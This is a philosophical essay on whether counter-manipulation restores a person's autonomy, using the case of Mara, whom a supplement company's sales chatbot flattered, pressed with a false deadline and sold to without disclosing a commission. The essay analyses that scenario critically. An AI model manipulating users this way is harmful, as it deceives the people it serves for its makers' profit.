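| Influencer | What the influencer thinks | What the evidence supports | Manipulation if we go by the influencer's view? | Manipulation if we go by the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
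| The friend | 30% is about right | 30% | No | No |
| The friend | The supplement is worthless | 80% | No | Yes |
| The friend, who wants Mara to save up for their vacation | The supplement works well | 30% | Yes | No |
| The salesperson | The supplement works well | 30% | No | Yes |

The last row implies that, on the restoration view, the friend's claim to be restoring something oddly depends on whether the people behind the chatbot were sincere. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser does not act manipulatively, even if he uses non-rational persuasion. So if those people believed in the supplement and thought Mara deserved the praise, the praise was not manipulation and the friend has no manipulation to undo, even though Mara's confidence would be just as inflated and unsupported. (The false deadline still counts as manipulation, provided someone at the company knew it was false.)

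Werner gives two odder cases. Egon thinks other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal whenever they serve him. By his own standard he never leads anyone astray, so he never counts as manipulating anyone, however ruthlessly he plays on their feelings. In the second case, a racist school principal believes a certain student ought to remain uneducated, but he treats her helpfully and respectfully out of professional habit. By his own standard he is leading her astray, so his kindness counts as manipulation.

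Going by the facts also has problems, according to Werner. By that standard, someone could manipulate another person by moving her attitudes toward what both of them, after serious reflection, sincerely think ideal. There may also be no fact about exactly how embarrassed Mara should be. Werner reports that Noggle later proposed using the influencer's view to judge individual conduct and objective criteria to judge public policy. This would fit Mara's case fairly well. Whether she should blame her friend depends largely on what the friend was trying to do, while a regulator deciding whether to allow shopping assistants that tease their users would want to know how the teasing affects them.

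### Method rather than result

On other accounts, the friend may have manipulated Mara even though she ends up with a better belief. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Mara heard the story about the office and felt herself blush. But if she thinks she has come to her senses and doesn't realize that the blush lowered her estimate, the influence is hidden and the friend has manipulated her.

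In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulation essentially involves deceiving the target about the manipulator's intentions. The friend does this if she passes off her story as office gossip, but not if she begins by saying "I'm going to put you off those pills".

Under both accounts, the friend could avoid the charge of manipulation by announcing what she is doing, even if she then embarrassed Mara just as badly. Announcing it would be an improvement, because Mara could tell her to stop, but it might not weaken the influence much. Barnhill points out that people are often clearly aware that someone is manipulating them into guilt or embarrassment, even as they feel it and act on it. Most people call guilt trips and nagging manipulation, even though both are hard to miss.

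Moti Gorin thinks manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Cohen sets out his full definition, on which one person manipulates another by deliberately and non-coercively influencing her to do something, if any of these conditions holds:

- The influencer believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- The influencer believes that she has sufficient reason, but this reason isn't what motivates him.
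- Her sufficient reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to do it in light of some other reason.
- He exploits means of influence that do not reliably track reasons.

If the definition is extended to beliefs, the friend does not meet the first two conditions, because Mara has good reason to be less confident and the friend steps in for that reason. But if Mara treats the laughter as a reason to doubt the supplement, the friend meets the third condition, because she has led Mara to the right conclusion through a consideration other than the one that justifies it. If the laughter only unsettles Mara, the friend meets the fourth, because her story would have lowered Mara's confidence just as much if a dozen excellent trials had supported the supplement.

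Cohen objects that the fourth condition is too broad, because it would also cover a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder, which doesn't reliably track reasons either. The loose reading of "bypassing" has the same problem. But the objection does little to defend the friend, because her story, unlike a pat on the shoulder, was meant to settle a question of fact.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes manipulation as a kind of negligence. Manipulators need not want the other person to make a mistake, but they don't care whether their method reveals reasons to her, and they don't choose it for that purpose. Klenk's example of well-meaning manipulation is a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where students will take more of it. The manager isn't trying to make students reason badly. At most, he accepts a poor basis for their choices as a side effect. Similarly,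 the friend chose the story because it would work quickly, so on Klenk's account she manipulates Mara even if every belief Mara ends up with is true.

A different friend might tell the same story because she expects a little embarrassment to make Mara ask herself what she actually knows about the pills. On Klenk's account, this friend wouldn't be manipulating Mara, because she chose the story for its power to reveal reasons. Klenk also describes a politician who wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, a cause she doesn't care about, and he counts this as manipulation. By the same reasoning, a friend who showed Mara the trials only because graphs impress her would be manipulating her with accurate evidence. Neither the restoration view nor the second-wrong view objects to correcting Mara openly, but on Klenk's account even a correction that looks open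 can be manipulative.

One of Cohen's cases involves something close to undoing an irrational influence. Michael advises Rachel to enroll in a master's program until the job market improves. He gives this advice because it is excellent, and he plans to do the same. But Rachel has a compulsion to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and speaks without enthusiasm to stop her from guessing his plans. Cohen judges that Michael acts manipulatively. Yet Michael's flat voice only keeps an irrational tendency from spoiling her decision, so he seems innocent on Noggle's 1996 account. Anyone who agrees with Cohen about Michael should probably also judge that Mara's friend acts manipulatively, since the friend's method is much rougher.

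### A matter of degree

Cases like this lead Cohen to doubt that any definition will work. His theory, as outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats manipulation as a cluster concept with no sharp boundary. Influences resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. In his view, we call an influence manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating a person like a mechanism. Features that make this description more apt include getting into the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects she doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

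The company's chatbot has most of these features. It flattered Mara about her health, kept quiet about the commission and sold her something under false pretenses while appearing to answer her question. The friend also influenced Mara's thinking and exploited a vulnerability without being open about it. But friends often tease each other, and Mara might well be glad to lose her false confidence, though not to be embarrassed. So the friend's remark is somewhat manipulative, but less so than the sale. The details could make it more or less manipulative. Cohen thinks an ulterior motive can matter more when the influencer starts the conversation than when the other person has asked for advice, so the remark might be less manipulative if Mara had asked for her friend's opinion of the pills.

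Cohen also holds that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and seems bad only because people think of extreme examples. He counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. If he is right, the friend can admit to manipulating Mara without admitting wrongdoing. Noggle and Cohen are still arguing about this. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announce two special issues. Noggle and Cohen criticize each other's theories in one, and four other philosophers comment in the other, which is due in March 2027.

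### How far a definition helps

Even if, on the best account, the friend did not manipulate Mara, defenders of the second-wrong view can keep their position, because their claim is about bypassing reason, whatever we call it. Noggle himself says that a person who offers non-manipulative counsel can still be pushy or cruel, or fail to respect the other person's right to reject it. Barnhill does not count drugging as manipulation, even in her example of a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy so that she will agree to cancel a trip. On her account, a drug that erased Mara's added confidence wouldn't manipulate her either, but slipping it into her tea could still be wrong.

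Even if the best account implies that the friend manipulated Mara, defenders of the restoration view can keep their position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and some circumstances remove the presumption altogether, as with misdirection in games. Defenders of restoration could argue that undoing an earlier manipulation is another such circumstance. They could also follow Sophie Gibert, who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, and ask which of Mara's rights the friend infringed.

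A definition of manipulation that included wrongness, such as "wrongful influence", would settle the matter, but we would then have to work out whether the friend had wronged Mara before we could tell whether she had manipulated her.

The choice of definition affects what each side has to explain. If manipulation means inducing faults, and the friend removed one without adding another, then she and the company did different kinds of things, and defenders of the second-wrong view have to say why what she did was wrong at all. If manipulation means influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons, they did the same kind of thing, and defenders of the restoration view have to explain why the friend's act was innocent. Mara doesn't have to choose between these definitions to complain that her friend knew about the commission and embarrassed her instead of telling her.

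## How could a second non-rational influence give autonomy back?

If Mara's friend had told her about the commission, Mara could have reasoned about it. The laughter at the office gave her nothing to reason about, yet on the restoration view it may have returned some of her autonomy. It isn't obvious how, since embarrassing someone out of a belief usually gives her no more control over her own judgment than flattering her into one.

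Defenders of the restoration view can answer with an argument about control. It owes most to Wilkinson, who defends some manipulative health campaigns in a similar way, and it is strongest with five premises:

1. By manipulating Mara, the company took control of her judgment about the supplement, which reduced her independence.
2. If nobody had stepped in, her judgment would have stayed under the company's control.
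3. The friend ended that control without taking control herself, and without making Mara worse at governing herself in some other way.
4. An influence violates a person's autonomy only if it leaves her with less autonomy than she would otherwise have had.
5. The friend did Mara no other wrong.

Conclusion: the friend did not wrong Mara, even though she bypassed Mara's reason.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. If the first three premises are true, Mara has more autonomy than she would have had if her friend had kept quiet. It then follows from premise 4 that the friend didn't violate Mara's autonomy, and from premise 5 that the friend did nothing else wrong.

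### Whether there was lasting control to end

Wilkinson compares California's wilting-cigarette advertisement with a campaign that encourages breast screening through sentimental appeals to family, maternal guilt and selective evidence. Both might make people healthier. But as far as he knows, nobody has manipulated women into avoiding screening, whereas tobacco companies spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy. The screening campaign would therefore subject women to control they had been free of. The anti-smoking advertisement may not reduce smokers' independence, because the tobacco companies had already taken it away.

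Premise 1 is thus partly an empirical claim. We know the chatbot added 40 points to Mara's confidence only because the example stipulates it. A friend who visits the next morning can see that she is confident and has a receipt, but not how much of her confidence came from the chatbot. Suppose Mara had already reached 65% by carefully weighing a magazine article, and the chatbot added only the last five points. A friend who took off 40 points would mostly be removing confidence that Mara had reached through her own judgment.

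People who dislike a choice may also be too quick to blame manipulation for it. Wilkinson (2025), in *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism*, argues that advocates of public health measures exaggerate the influence of marketing for unhealthy products. If he is right, some campaigners manipulate people in the mistaken belief that they are countering an earlier manipulation.

Wilkinson himself raises a different doubt about premise 2, which is that manipulated people might come to their senses without help. Mara's pleasure at the praise will fade, and she may notice next Tuesday that the offer that "ends tonight" is still running. In that case, we should compare what the friend achieved with how far Mara's confidence would have fallen anyway. A fright that stopped her from thinking about supplements at all might even delay her recovery. Wilkinson says counter-manipulation could speed recovery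 by starting people on critical inquiry, slow it by interfering, or make no difference, and he doubts that anyone knows which.

Recovery is uncertain in Mara's case. In *Market nudges and autonomy*, Ivanković and Engelen (2023) discuss R. L. Arrington's claim that customers are unlikely to buy a product again after an advertisement has misled them. They reply that customers may forget the purchase or never notice that anyone steered them. Even customers who do notice may not believe it made a difference, since people tend to think they resist marketing better than others do. Buyers also make up reasons afterwards for whatever they bought. This is easy with a supplement, because buyers can't tell whether it prevented an illness. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for Mara's pills than for an obviously faulty product, such as a leaking kettle.

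### Four ways out of a manipulation

Premise 3 requires de-manipulation, which leaves the person under nobody's control. Wilkinson describes four ways a manipulative campaign might do this. It might jolt people into realizing that there is another side to the story, so that they think for themselves. They might dismiss what everyone has said as lies or distortion. The conflicting messages might make them wary and therefore harder to manipulate. Or they might stop paying attention to anything they hear.

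Wilkinson counts all four as escapes from manipulation, but they would leave Mara in very different states.

| Route | Does it undo what the chatbot did? | Would Mara respond to a good new trial of the supplement? |
|---|---|---|
| A jolt into thinking | Yes, if she asks how she became so confident | Yes |
| General disbelief | Yes | No, she dismisses it along with everything else |
| Wariness | Not by itself, though it helps her with the next sales pitch | Yes, if she is wary of sellers and not of everyone |
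| Switching off | No, she stays at 70% | No, she never reads it |

Switching off works better for Wilkinson's smokers than for Mara. Tobacco marketing was continuous, so a smoker who stopped listening escaped further influence. The chatbot manipulated Mara once, and if she stops listening now, her inflated confidence will remain. Wariness mainly protects her from future influences, and it could even make her distrust the friend, who is the latest person to try to change her mind.

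General disbelief brings Mara down from 70% and leaves nobody else in control of her judgment. But if she treats a well-run trial and a sales pitch as equally worthless, she will find it harder to look after her health, which was her original aim. Independence is only one part of autonomy, and a person can gain it by becoming unable to learn from anyone. Premise 3 therefore also requires the friend not to make Mara worse at governing herself.

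The jolt is the only route that passes both tests. Suppose the story about the office makes Mara ask what she knows about the pills. She realizes she has read nothing about them, looks up the trials and forms a new estimate. The embarrassment bypassed her reason, but she reached the new estimate by weighing the evidence herself.

That estimate need not be 30%. If the trials are fairly good, Mara may settle on 55%, and a friend who wanted her to think for herself has to accept this. The route that does most for Mara's autonomy is therefore the one that gives her friend the least control over what Mara ends up believing. This is consistent with Wilkinson's argument, because he asks only whether anyone still controls her. It is harder to reconcile with the restoration view. Defenders of that view excuse the friend's influence because it returns Mara to what she would have believed without the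 chatbot, but the jolt restores her ability to judge the matter and may not restore her old belief.

### Removing a bias and opposing it

Debiasing means reducing the effect of a reasoning error. One can remove the cause of the error or set an opposite influence against it.

A cooling-off period removes a cause, because the false deadline loses most of its force if the law lets Mara cancel the order within two weeks. In the passages Collins quotes, Hausman and Welch put mandated choice in the same group, since it requires people to state a preference instead of being given a default. An employer who makes all staff say yes or no to a pension plan prevents inertia from determining their choice, without favoring either answer. According to Hausman and Welch, such measures apparently strengthen a person's ability to choose rationally.

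Training in reasoning can also remove a cause. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gerd Gigerenzer describes teaching laypeople and experts to use absolute risks and simple decision tools. Suppose the chatbot had told Mara, truthfully, that the supplement halves the risk of some illness. If she had learned to ask about absolute risks, she might have discovered that the risk falls from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. She could ask the same question about the next product without her friend there. Gigerenzer accepts nudging as a technique, but he objects to justifying it by pointing to our irrationality, because that makes education look hopeless and distracts attention from institutions that exploit us.

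The friend's story about the office instead sets a fear of looking foolish against the effect of the flattery. This method requires more knowledge. A legislator who gives Mara two weeks to change her mind only has to know that haste makes people choose badly, and needs no opinion about the supplement. A friend who wants to cancel a push of 40 points has to know that it was 40 and push back exactly as hard. The friend also has to know where Mara should end up because, as Hausman points out, anyone who regards a choice as flawed and in need of correction needs some standard of correctness.

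Suppose the friend does know, and offsets the flattery exactly. Mara now has two biases. Flattery adds 40 points to her confidence in a product whenever a seller praises her, and fear of ridicule subtracts 40 points whenever she can imagine her friend's colleagues laughing. Over the next month she considers two more products.

| Product | What her own reasons support | Effect of flattery | Effect of fear | Her estimate |
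|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplement | 30% | +40 | −40 | 30% |
| A useful medicine that people joke about, from a pharmacist who pays no compliments | 80% | None | −40 | 40% |
| A useless herbal tea from a charming seller, which nobody at the office has heard of | 10% | +40 | None | 50% |

Mara's estimates for the three products average 40%, which is the average her own reasons support. But two of the three are wrong by 40 points, and she now has more faith in the useless tea than in the useful medicine. Her estimate for the supplement is right only because both biases acted on it. Without the friend's remark, she would have been right about the medicine. By correcting one belief, the friend has made her a worse judge of other things, so premise 3 is false on this version of events.

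A public campaign can produce the same illusion across a population. Suppose a certain risk of smoking is 30%, according to the evidence. If half the smokers in a town think the risk is zero, and an alarming advertisement convinces the other half that it is 60%, the average belief matches the evidence even though no smoker has an accurate belief.

A better way to oppose a bias is to correct for it knowingly. If Mara knows that her kitchen scale reads 40 grams too high, she subtracts 40 grams, and she stops when she buys a new scale. If she knew that praise inflates her confidence, she could likewise lower her estimate, but only when someone had praised her. She would get all three products right because she would be making the correction for a reason. To do this, she has to know about the praise and its effect on her, which the friend could have told her.

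### Nudges that work through reasoning

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Neil Levy rejects the assumption we have made so far that a counter-nudge bypasses reason. He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons. A default, for example, works as an implicit recommendation, and following a recommendation is often sensible. In one experiment he discusses, 54% of lung specialists chose to order a scan for a patient, but when other specialists were told that the patient was already due to have the scan, only 29% canceled it. The researchers attributed this to an irrational bias toward leaving things as they are. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

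If Levy is right, Mara's assistant could put the best trials at the top of her search results without bypassing her reasoning. She would take the order as a hint about what is worth reading, and she would be right to. Levy thinks harmful nudges also work through reasoning, but by giving people bad reasons, much as lies do. Mara concluded from the false deadline that she would lose something by waiting. On this account, the company gave her a bad reason and the assistant then gives her a better one. The second-wrong view would not apply to either of them, because neither bypasses her reasoning.

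The friend's story about the office is harder to defend this way, because people who know nothing about a supplement can't recommend for or against it by laughing. Levy could say that Mara's sensitivity to ridicule is a reasoning mechanism that has misfired. Parmer is sympathetic to Levy's approach but thinks this kind of answer needs more support. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. To say that a mechanism misfires when someone responds to the advertisement, we need to know what the mechanism is and how it works. In Parmer's view, Levy mostly describes its symptoms, such as being fast and effortless.

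Levy makes a more modest claim in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, where he defends "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. Suppose Mara gets defensive whenever her friend mentions the supplement, so the friend asks Mara's sister to show her the trials. The trials are equally good evidence whoever brings them, so the choice of messenger works on something other than Mara's reasoning. But it is still the evidence that changes her mind. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replied that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy in certain uses and circumstances. For example, the nudge might threaten Mara's autonomy if her sister brought only the unfavorable trials, because Mara would then be responding to only part of the evidence.

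Parmer offers his own test for when a person reasons well under a nudge. He thinks nudges work through heuristics, simple rules that people use to decide without weighing everything. One is to take the first option that is good enough. He sets three conditions for a responsible nudge:

- The heuristic is a good rule for the situation.
- Using it draws on the person's own view of what matters.
- She can set it aside if she sees a stronger reason to do something else, or a reason to disregard the rule.

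The reordered search results can meet these conditions. If Mara reads the first study that looks solid, it will be a good one by her own standards, and she can keep scrolling if she suspects the assistant of bias. Parmer notes that researchers have not directly tested whether people's own reasons interrupt a nudge in this way. The story about the office fails the first condition, because "avoid what strangers laugh at" is a bad rule for finding out whether a pill works.

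But even a nudge that meets all three conditions may leave someone else in control. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks at the entrance and better ones by the cash registers. Many customers sensibly take the first snack that is good enough, though they could walk past the display if they saw a reason to. The grocer still gets them to buy the worse snack for his own profit. Parmer thinks the grocer manipulates them by relying on their ability to guide themselves. Mara's assistant could do the same if it always listed first whatever its makers wanted her to believe. Premise 3 therefore requires both that the method work through Mara's reasoning and that nobody use her reasoning to steer her to a conclusion chosen in advance.

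### One more nudge in a crowded market

Mara meets many commercial influences besides the chatbot. Ivanković and Engelen describe how companies steer customers by arranging their options. In an example from the psychologist Dan Ariely, *The Economist* offered a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together for $125. Of 100 students, 84 chose the combined offer and 16 chose the web subscription. Without the print-only option, only 32 students chose the combined offer and 68 chose the web subscription. Hardly anyone wants print alone at the price of both, but including it makes the combined offer look like a bargain.

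Ivanković and Engelen think such market nudges threaten autonomy more than government nudges do. A democratic government is supposed to keep its nudges mild, respect people's own view of their interests, and justify itself in public, while a company has no comparable duties. Companies also compete, so their nudges pile up, which Ivanković and Engelen call nudge stacking. Someone who could easily resist any one nudge may not resist them all, and resisting uses up attention she needs for other things. They expect this to be hardest on poor people, whose attention is already under strain. They admit that the evidence is thin, and that some nudges may cancel each other out and people may learn to ignore the rest.

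Ivanković and Engelen consider the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's suggestion to "meet fire with fire" by countering market nudges with government ones. They reject it because the government's nudges would add to those people already face, and because companies can invent new ones faster than officials can answer them. Giacoletto (2018), in *An offer they can refuse?*, defends government counter-nudges if they are transparent, public and easy to resist. But he also reports that British companies spent £143 million on advertising junk food in 2016, while public services spent £5.2 million on awareness campaigns, so a government that tried to match the companies nudge for nudge would probably lose.

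Premise 3 could therefore hold for each counter-nudge alone but not for a hundred together. If Mara's assistant answers every sales trick with one of its own, she may have twice as many pressures to keep track of, even if each pair cancels out.

Ivanković and Engelen would rather reduce the number of nudges. They suggest requiring advertisements to contain some information about the product and making companies disclose their methods. They also point to São Paulo, which in 2006 removed advertising from its public spaces, including buses and taxis. Mara's assistant could likewise hide countdown timers from her. Like a cooling-off period, this removes a cause of error and leaves the choice to her, although she should know the assistant is doing it.

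### Exchanging one controller for another

Suppose the friend merely replaces the company's manipulation with her own. Wilkinson considers this kind of substitution in the case of the smoker who quits for fear of impotence. Tobacco marketing manipulated him before, and the health department manipulates him now, so the two outcomes don't differ in autonomy. Wilkinson argues that quitting is still the better outcome because the smoker is healthier.

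Replacing the glamour with fear leaves the smoker no more autonomous than before, because he still hasn't regained his freedom from other people's control. He could even end up less autonomous, if the fear is harder to shake off than the glamour was or spreads to other parts of his life.

Wilkinson thinks this argument is "a little too quick". It assumes that de-manipulation, which would have been better for the smoker's autonomy, was not possible. Health is also not always the most important value, since the pleasure and cheapness of junk food might outweigh the benefits of fruit and vegetables. Some methods of manipulation are also worse than others. He thinks lying about the health effects of cigarettes is worse than selling them with a wordless cowboy, though that may be bad too. Substitution is therefore defensible only if the new manipulator's methods are no worse than the old one's.

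Under this last condition, because the company lied to Mara about a deadline, her friend may tell her a lie that is about as serious, but may not tell her that the pills destroy the liver. If the company had lied about her liver, the friend could do so too. Mara might reasonably ask why the company's behavior should decide how her friend may treat her.

Substitution is also a problem for premise 4, according to which an influence violates autonomy only if it leaves the person with less autonomy than she would otherwise have had. If a rival company's chatbot flatters Mara into switching to its own supplement, which costs the same and works no better, she is just as manipulated as before. Premise 4 then implies that the rival has not violated her autonomy, which is hard to believe, since it did the same thing as the first company. The switch brings her no benefit that could justify it, but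 the rival would have taken control of her judgment even if its pills were slightly better.

Hausman and Welch say that when a person's weaknesses would have affected her choice anyway, someone who shapes the choice arguably leaves it no less her own. But anyone who shapes it deliberately still imposes their will on her. The argument goes wrong because Premise 4 covers only how much of the choice is Mara's own and leaves out whether the influencer has imposed their will on her.

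Defenders of the restoration view can repair the premise by saying that an influence violates a person's autonomy only if it leaves her with less autonomy than she would otherwise have had, or puts her under the influencer's control. On this version, the rival company violates Mara's autonomy, and so does a friend who rules her by fear, but a friend who jolts her into thinking does not. The repaired argument still supports de-manipulation, but it no longer supports merely substituting one manipulation for another. Anyone defending such a substitution would have to argue, as Wilkinson suggests at one point, that the benefit to health overrides the wrong.

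Premise 5 is where defenders of the second-wrong view will object, even if they accept everything else. They think the friend failed to respect Mara by bypassing her reason, whatever happened to her autonomy afterwards. The argument cannot refute them, because premise 5 assumes that they are mistaken. If the other premises are true, though, Mara's complaint cannot be that her friend left her with less autonomy. (Enoch would add that she may still have less than an honest conversation would have given her.)

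The friend may also have wronged Mara in more ordinary ways. Wilkinson warns that health promoters who use manipulative tricks risk their reputations and the public's trust, and a friend has more trust to lose than a health department. If Mara finds out why her friend told her that story about the office, she may suspect that the next story about a colleague is also meant to stop her from buying something.

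## Is a person who has been nudged back fully autonomous?

Mara may have more autonomy after hearing her friend's story than if her friend had said nothing, but still less than she could have had. Enoch thinks every effective nudge leaves a shortfall of this kind, even one that only cancels another nudge. It is hard to say what is missing. Suppose you know that your partner gives in more easily after a good meal, so you wait until after dinner to bring up the vacation, and she agrees to your favorite destination. You haven't threatened her, lied to her or removed any option, and she may enjoy the trip more than the one she would have picked before dinner. Enoch suggests that anyone who sees nothing wrong with this imagine a relationship in which almost every conversation goes this way.

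### The final say and one's own commitments

Enoch separates two values that usually go together. Sovereignty is having the final say over what one does, and non-alienation is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. He imagines being on a diet for reasons that matter a great deal to him, such as staying alive for the people he loves. A dessert appears and he eats it. Nobody forced him, so he was sovereign, but he acted against his own commitments. If his son, who knows this weakness, instead takes the dessert away despite Enoch's protests, Enoch's life fits his deep commitments better, but he no longer has the final say.

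A well-designed nudge seems to damage neither value. In his main example, Enoch keeps kosher, is sometimes weak-willed around bacon, and eats lunch every day in a cafeteria that serves it. The owner knows that people tend to take whatever is at eye level, so she puts the bacon above or below it. He can still take the bacon with no added burden, and when he passes it up, he acts on his religious commitment. Yet he seems to have lost something through the owner's help.

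Enoch explains the missing element with an analogy to archery. An archer can shoot skillfully but hit the bullseye by luck, in which case the hit isn't due to her skill and isn't a full achievement. Virtue epistemologists similarly hold that knowledge requires a person to reach the truth through her own intellectual abilities. Enoch says that a fully autonomous choice likewise fits the person's commitments because of his own decision. Someone who resists bacon at eye level keeps kosher by his own decision, but if the owner has moved the bacon, her arrangement is much of the reason he keeps kosher.

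### What "because" means

Enoch takes the "because" to be explanatory and not merely causal, since every choice has countless causes. His parents' meeting 55 years ago is one cause of his resisting the bacon, but nobody would mention it to explain his choice. A kind word from a co-worker that morning or the temperature in the cafeteria might also have helped him resist, but neither makes his restraint less his own. If the bacon was at eye level, a good explanation is that the choice was his and he keeps kosher. If the owner moved it to steer him, an explanation that leaves her out is a poor one.

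Whether an explanation is good depends on context. We normally explain a fire by pointing to the match and take the oxygen for granted. In a room where sparks are routine and a system is supposed to keep oxygen out, we would point to that system's failure instead.

A choice can be more or less autonomous, since several things can share in explaining it. If hardly anyone opts out of a default pension plan, the default explains almost all of an employee's saving and her decision explains very little. The weaker the default's effect, the more her decision explains. Enoch accepts that, on this account, people are rarely fully autonomous. Even a dean who grants a request partly because the department's presentation looked nice falls slightly short.

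The nudger's intention matters for the same reason. Suppose the owner put the bacon in the same place to increase her profits, with no thought of anyone's religion. The effect on Enoch is the same, but it seems to reduce his autonomy less. A good explanation of what he did would include a plan to steer him, but usually not an accident of shelving. Enoch can therefore treat nudges as special while agreeing that every cafeteria layout influences people. He doesn't make intention essential, however, and allows that social structures can nudge people without anyone planning it. That is useful in Mara's case, because perhaps nobody at the company intended the flattery.

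### Nudges that cancel nudges

Some nudges look harmless even to people who worry about other nudges. A cafeteria might put up a sign saying that it has placed the salads at eye level and the fries just below. Enoch might leave his chocolate in the department office to eat less of it. A government might nudge people to counteract advertising. In each case, a full explanation of what the person does has to mention the nudge, so Enoch thinks each case falls short of full autonomy. The sign reduces the shortfall, because a customer's decision to walk past it and enter also helps explain why she ends up with a salad.

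He therefore ranks counter-nudges below exposing the manipulation. A counter-nudge will fall short even if it increases a person's autonomy on balance, for instance by keeping her from a self-destructive choice.

Other philosophers worry less about nudging. *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture* (2015) denies that arranging people's options necessarily puts them under someone else's rule. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, defends nudging that is suitably transparent and under democratic control. Enoch could accept much of this, since a person can be free of others' control and still not be fully responsible for living by her own commitments. Mara's case also doesn't meet Schmidt's condition of democratic control, because she has no vote on which stories her friend tells.

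A harder problem for Enoch is that exposure also seems to fail his test. If someone asks why Mara canceled her order, an excellent answer is "because her friend told her about the commission," which mentions the friend. Enoch considers a similar case, in which he decides not to eat a dish after someone tells him it contains bacon. He replies that the information helps explain his choice, but the way it reached him does not. He adds that information feeds into his reasoning, while a nudge arguably bypasses it, though he admits that this second point goes beyond his original condition. So we cannot use the explanatory test to distinguish the honest friend from the sly one unless we also ask whether the friend bypassed Mara's reasoning.

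This concession weakens another of his claims, that a nudge can break the link even when the person is reasoning extremely well. If well-designed nudges give people reasons, as Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, they also contribute to people's reasoning, and Enoch has to explain why such nudges don't get the same exemption. His best answer is the point about delivery. Suppose Mara's assistant puts the best trials at the top of her search results, and she reads them because of their position. If she would have found them just as convincing on page three, her reasoning explains what she concluded. But if she believes them because they came first, their position explains her conclusion as well.

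### Mara's canceled order

Enoch's account is about choices, so we can apply it first to Mara's order. Suppose she is committed to buying a remedy only when she has good reason to trust it. After the story about the office, her confidence falls to 30% and she cancels the order.

| What happens | Does Mara have the final say? | Does the result fit her commitment? | Does her own decision explain the fit? |
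|---|---|---|---|
| She orders after the chatbot's flattery | Not fully, because it lied about the deadline | No | There is no fit to explain |
| Her friend secretly cancels the order | No | Yes | No |
| She cancels after the story about the office | Mostly, though she still believes the deadline was real | Yes | Only partly |
| She cancels after hearing about the commission, the flattery and the deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

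The first row relies on Enoch's suggestion in *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?* that misinforming someone about her options may violate her sovereignty. The story about the office does not correct the misinformation. Mara cancels believing that she is giving up a bargain, and she may hurry again if the same offer appears next week.

But Mara's 30% confidence is a belief, and an account of choices may not apply to it. Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for judging that p*, complain that philosophers have begun to talk about nudging beliefs without giving sustained attention to how the idea carries over from behavior. Enoch sees an important difference between choices and beliefs. It can make sense to choose your own romantic partner even if your mother would choose better, because it matters that the choice is yours. But if Mara recognizes that a pharmacist is a better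 judge of supplements than she is, it would be irrational to stick to her own estimate because it is hers, just as it would be irrational to judge a liquid's temperature with her finger when she has a good thermometer.

So concern for her autonomy gives Mara no reason to think less of a well-supported estimate just because someone else supplied it. Even an estimate produced by a nudge might be justified. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann argues that nudges that work through non-rational mechanisms can, in the right circumstances, produce justified beliefs and even knowledge.

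The friend's reasons differ from Mara's. Enoch imagines that he is far too impressed by television personalities with deep voices. You know that one of them is about to mislead him about a political question, so you keep him busy during the broadcast. Enoch thinks you have violated his autonomy and had a reason not to do it, though other reasons might outweigh it. Similarly, the way Mara reached 30% may be a defect in how her friend treated her without being a defect in her belief.

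### Her earlier judgment or her friend's remark

Whether Mara's return to 30% reflects her own earlier judgment or her friend's remark depends on what we want to explain. The remark explains why she is at 30% rather than 70%. But her original grounds, such as her doubts about miracle pills, may explain why she is at 30% rather than 10% or 55%, and her friend had nothing to do with those.

Her old grounds are the answer to the second question only if her earlier belief has resumed. If fear of ridicule is holding her at 30%, and would do so whatever she used to think, her friend's remark is the answer to both questions. Enoch's view that autonomy comes in degrees therefore allows a distinction he doesn't draw. A neutralizer who lets Mara's own grounds shape her belief again leaves her closer to full autonomy than one who merely produces the same number.

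The shortfall may also shrink with time. Suppose that a month later Mara turns down a different supplement because of her old doubts about miracle pills. Her friend's remark is now a remote cause of her caution, and we might explain her caution well without mentioning it. But the shortfall may not shrink. Fratantonio argues that strong forms of epistemic paternalism, which interferes with people's inquiries to improve their beliefs, may give them true beliefs and even knowledge, but she doesn't expect it to make them better epistemic agents overall. Mara could likewise be right about this supplement and still be just as easy to flatter.

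### Whether the neutralizer can drop out

Defenders of the restoration view might say that even on the first evening the friend shouldn't appear in the explanation, because she only removed an interference. *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) discusses a very similar case, in which an archer, Archie, shoots skillfully, a freak gust blows his arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. He hits the target, but this is not an achievement, because luck intervened between his skill and his success. In another version there is no wind, but Archie happens to choose the only target without an invisible force field in front of it. He could easily have failed, but the hit is an achievement because nothing interfered with his arrow.

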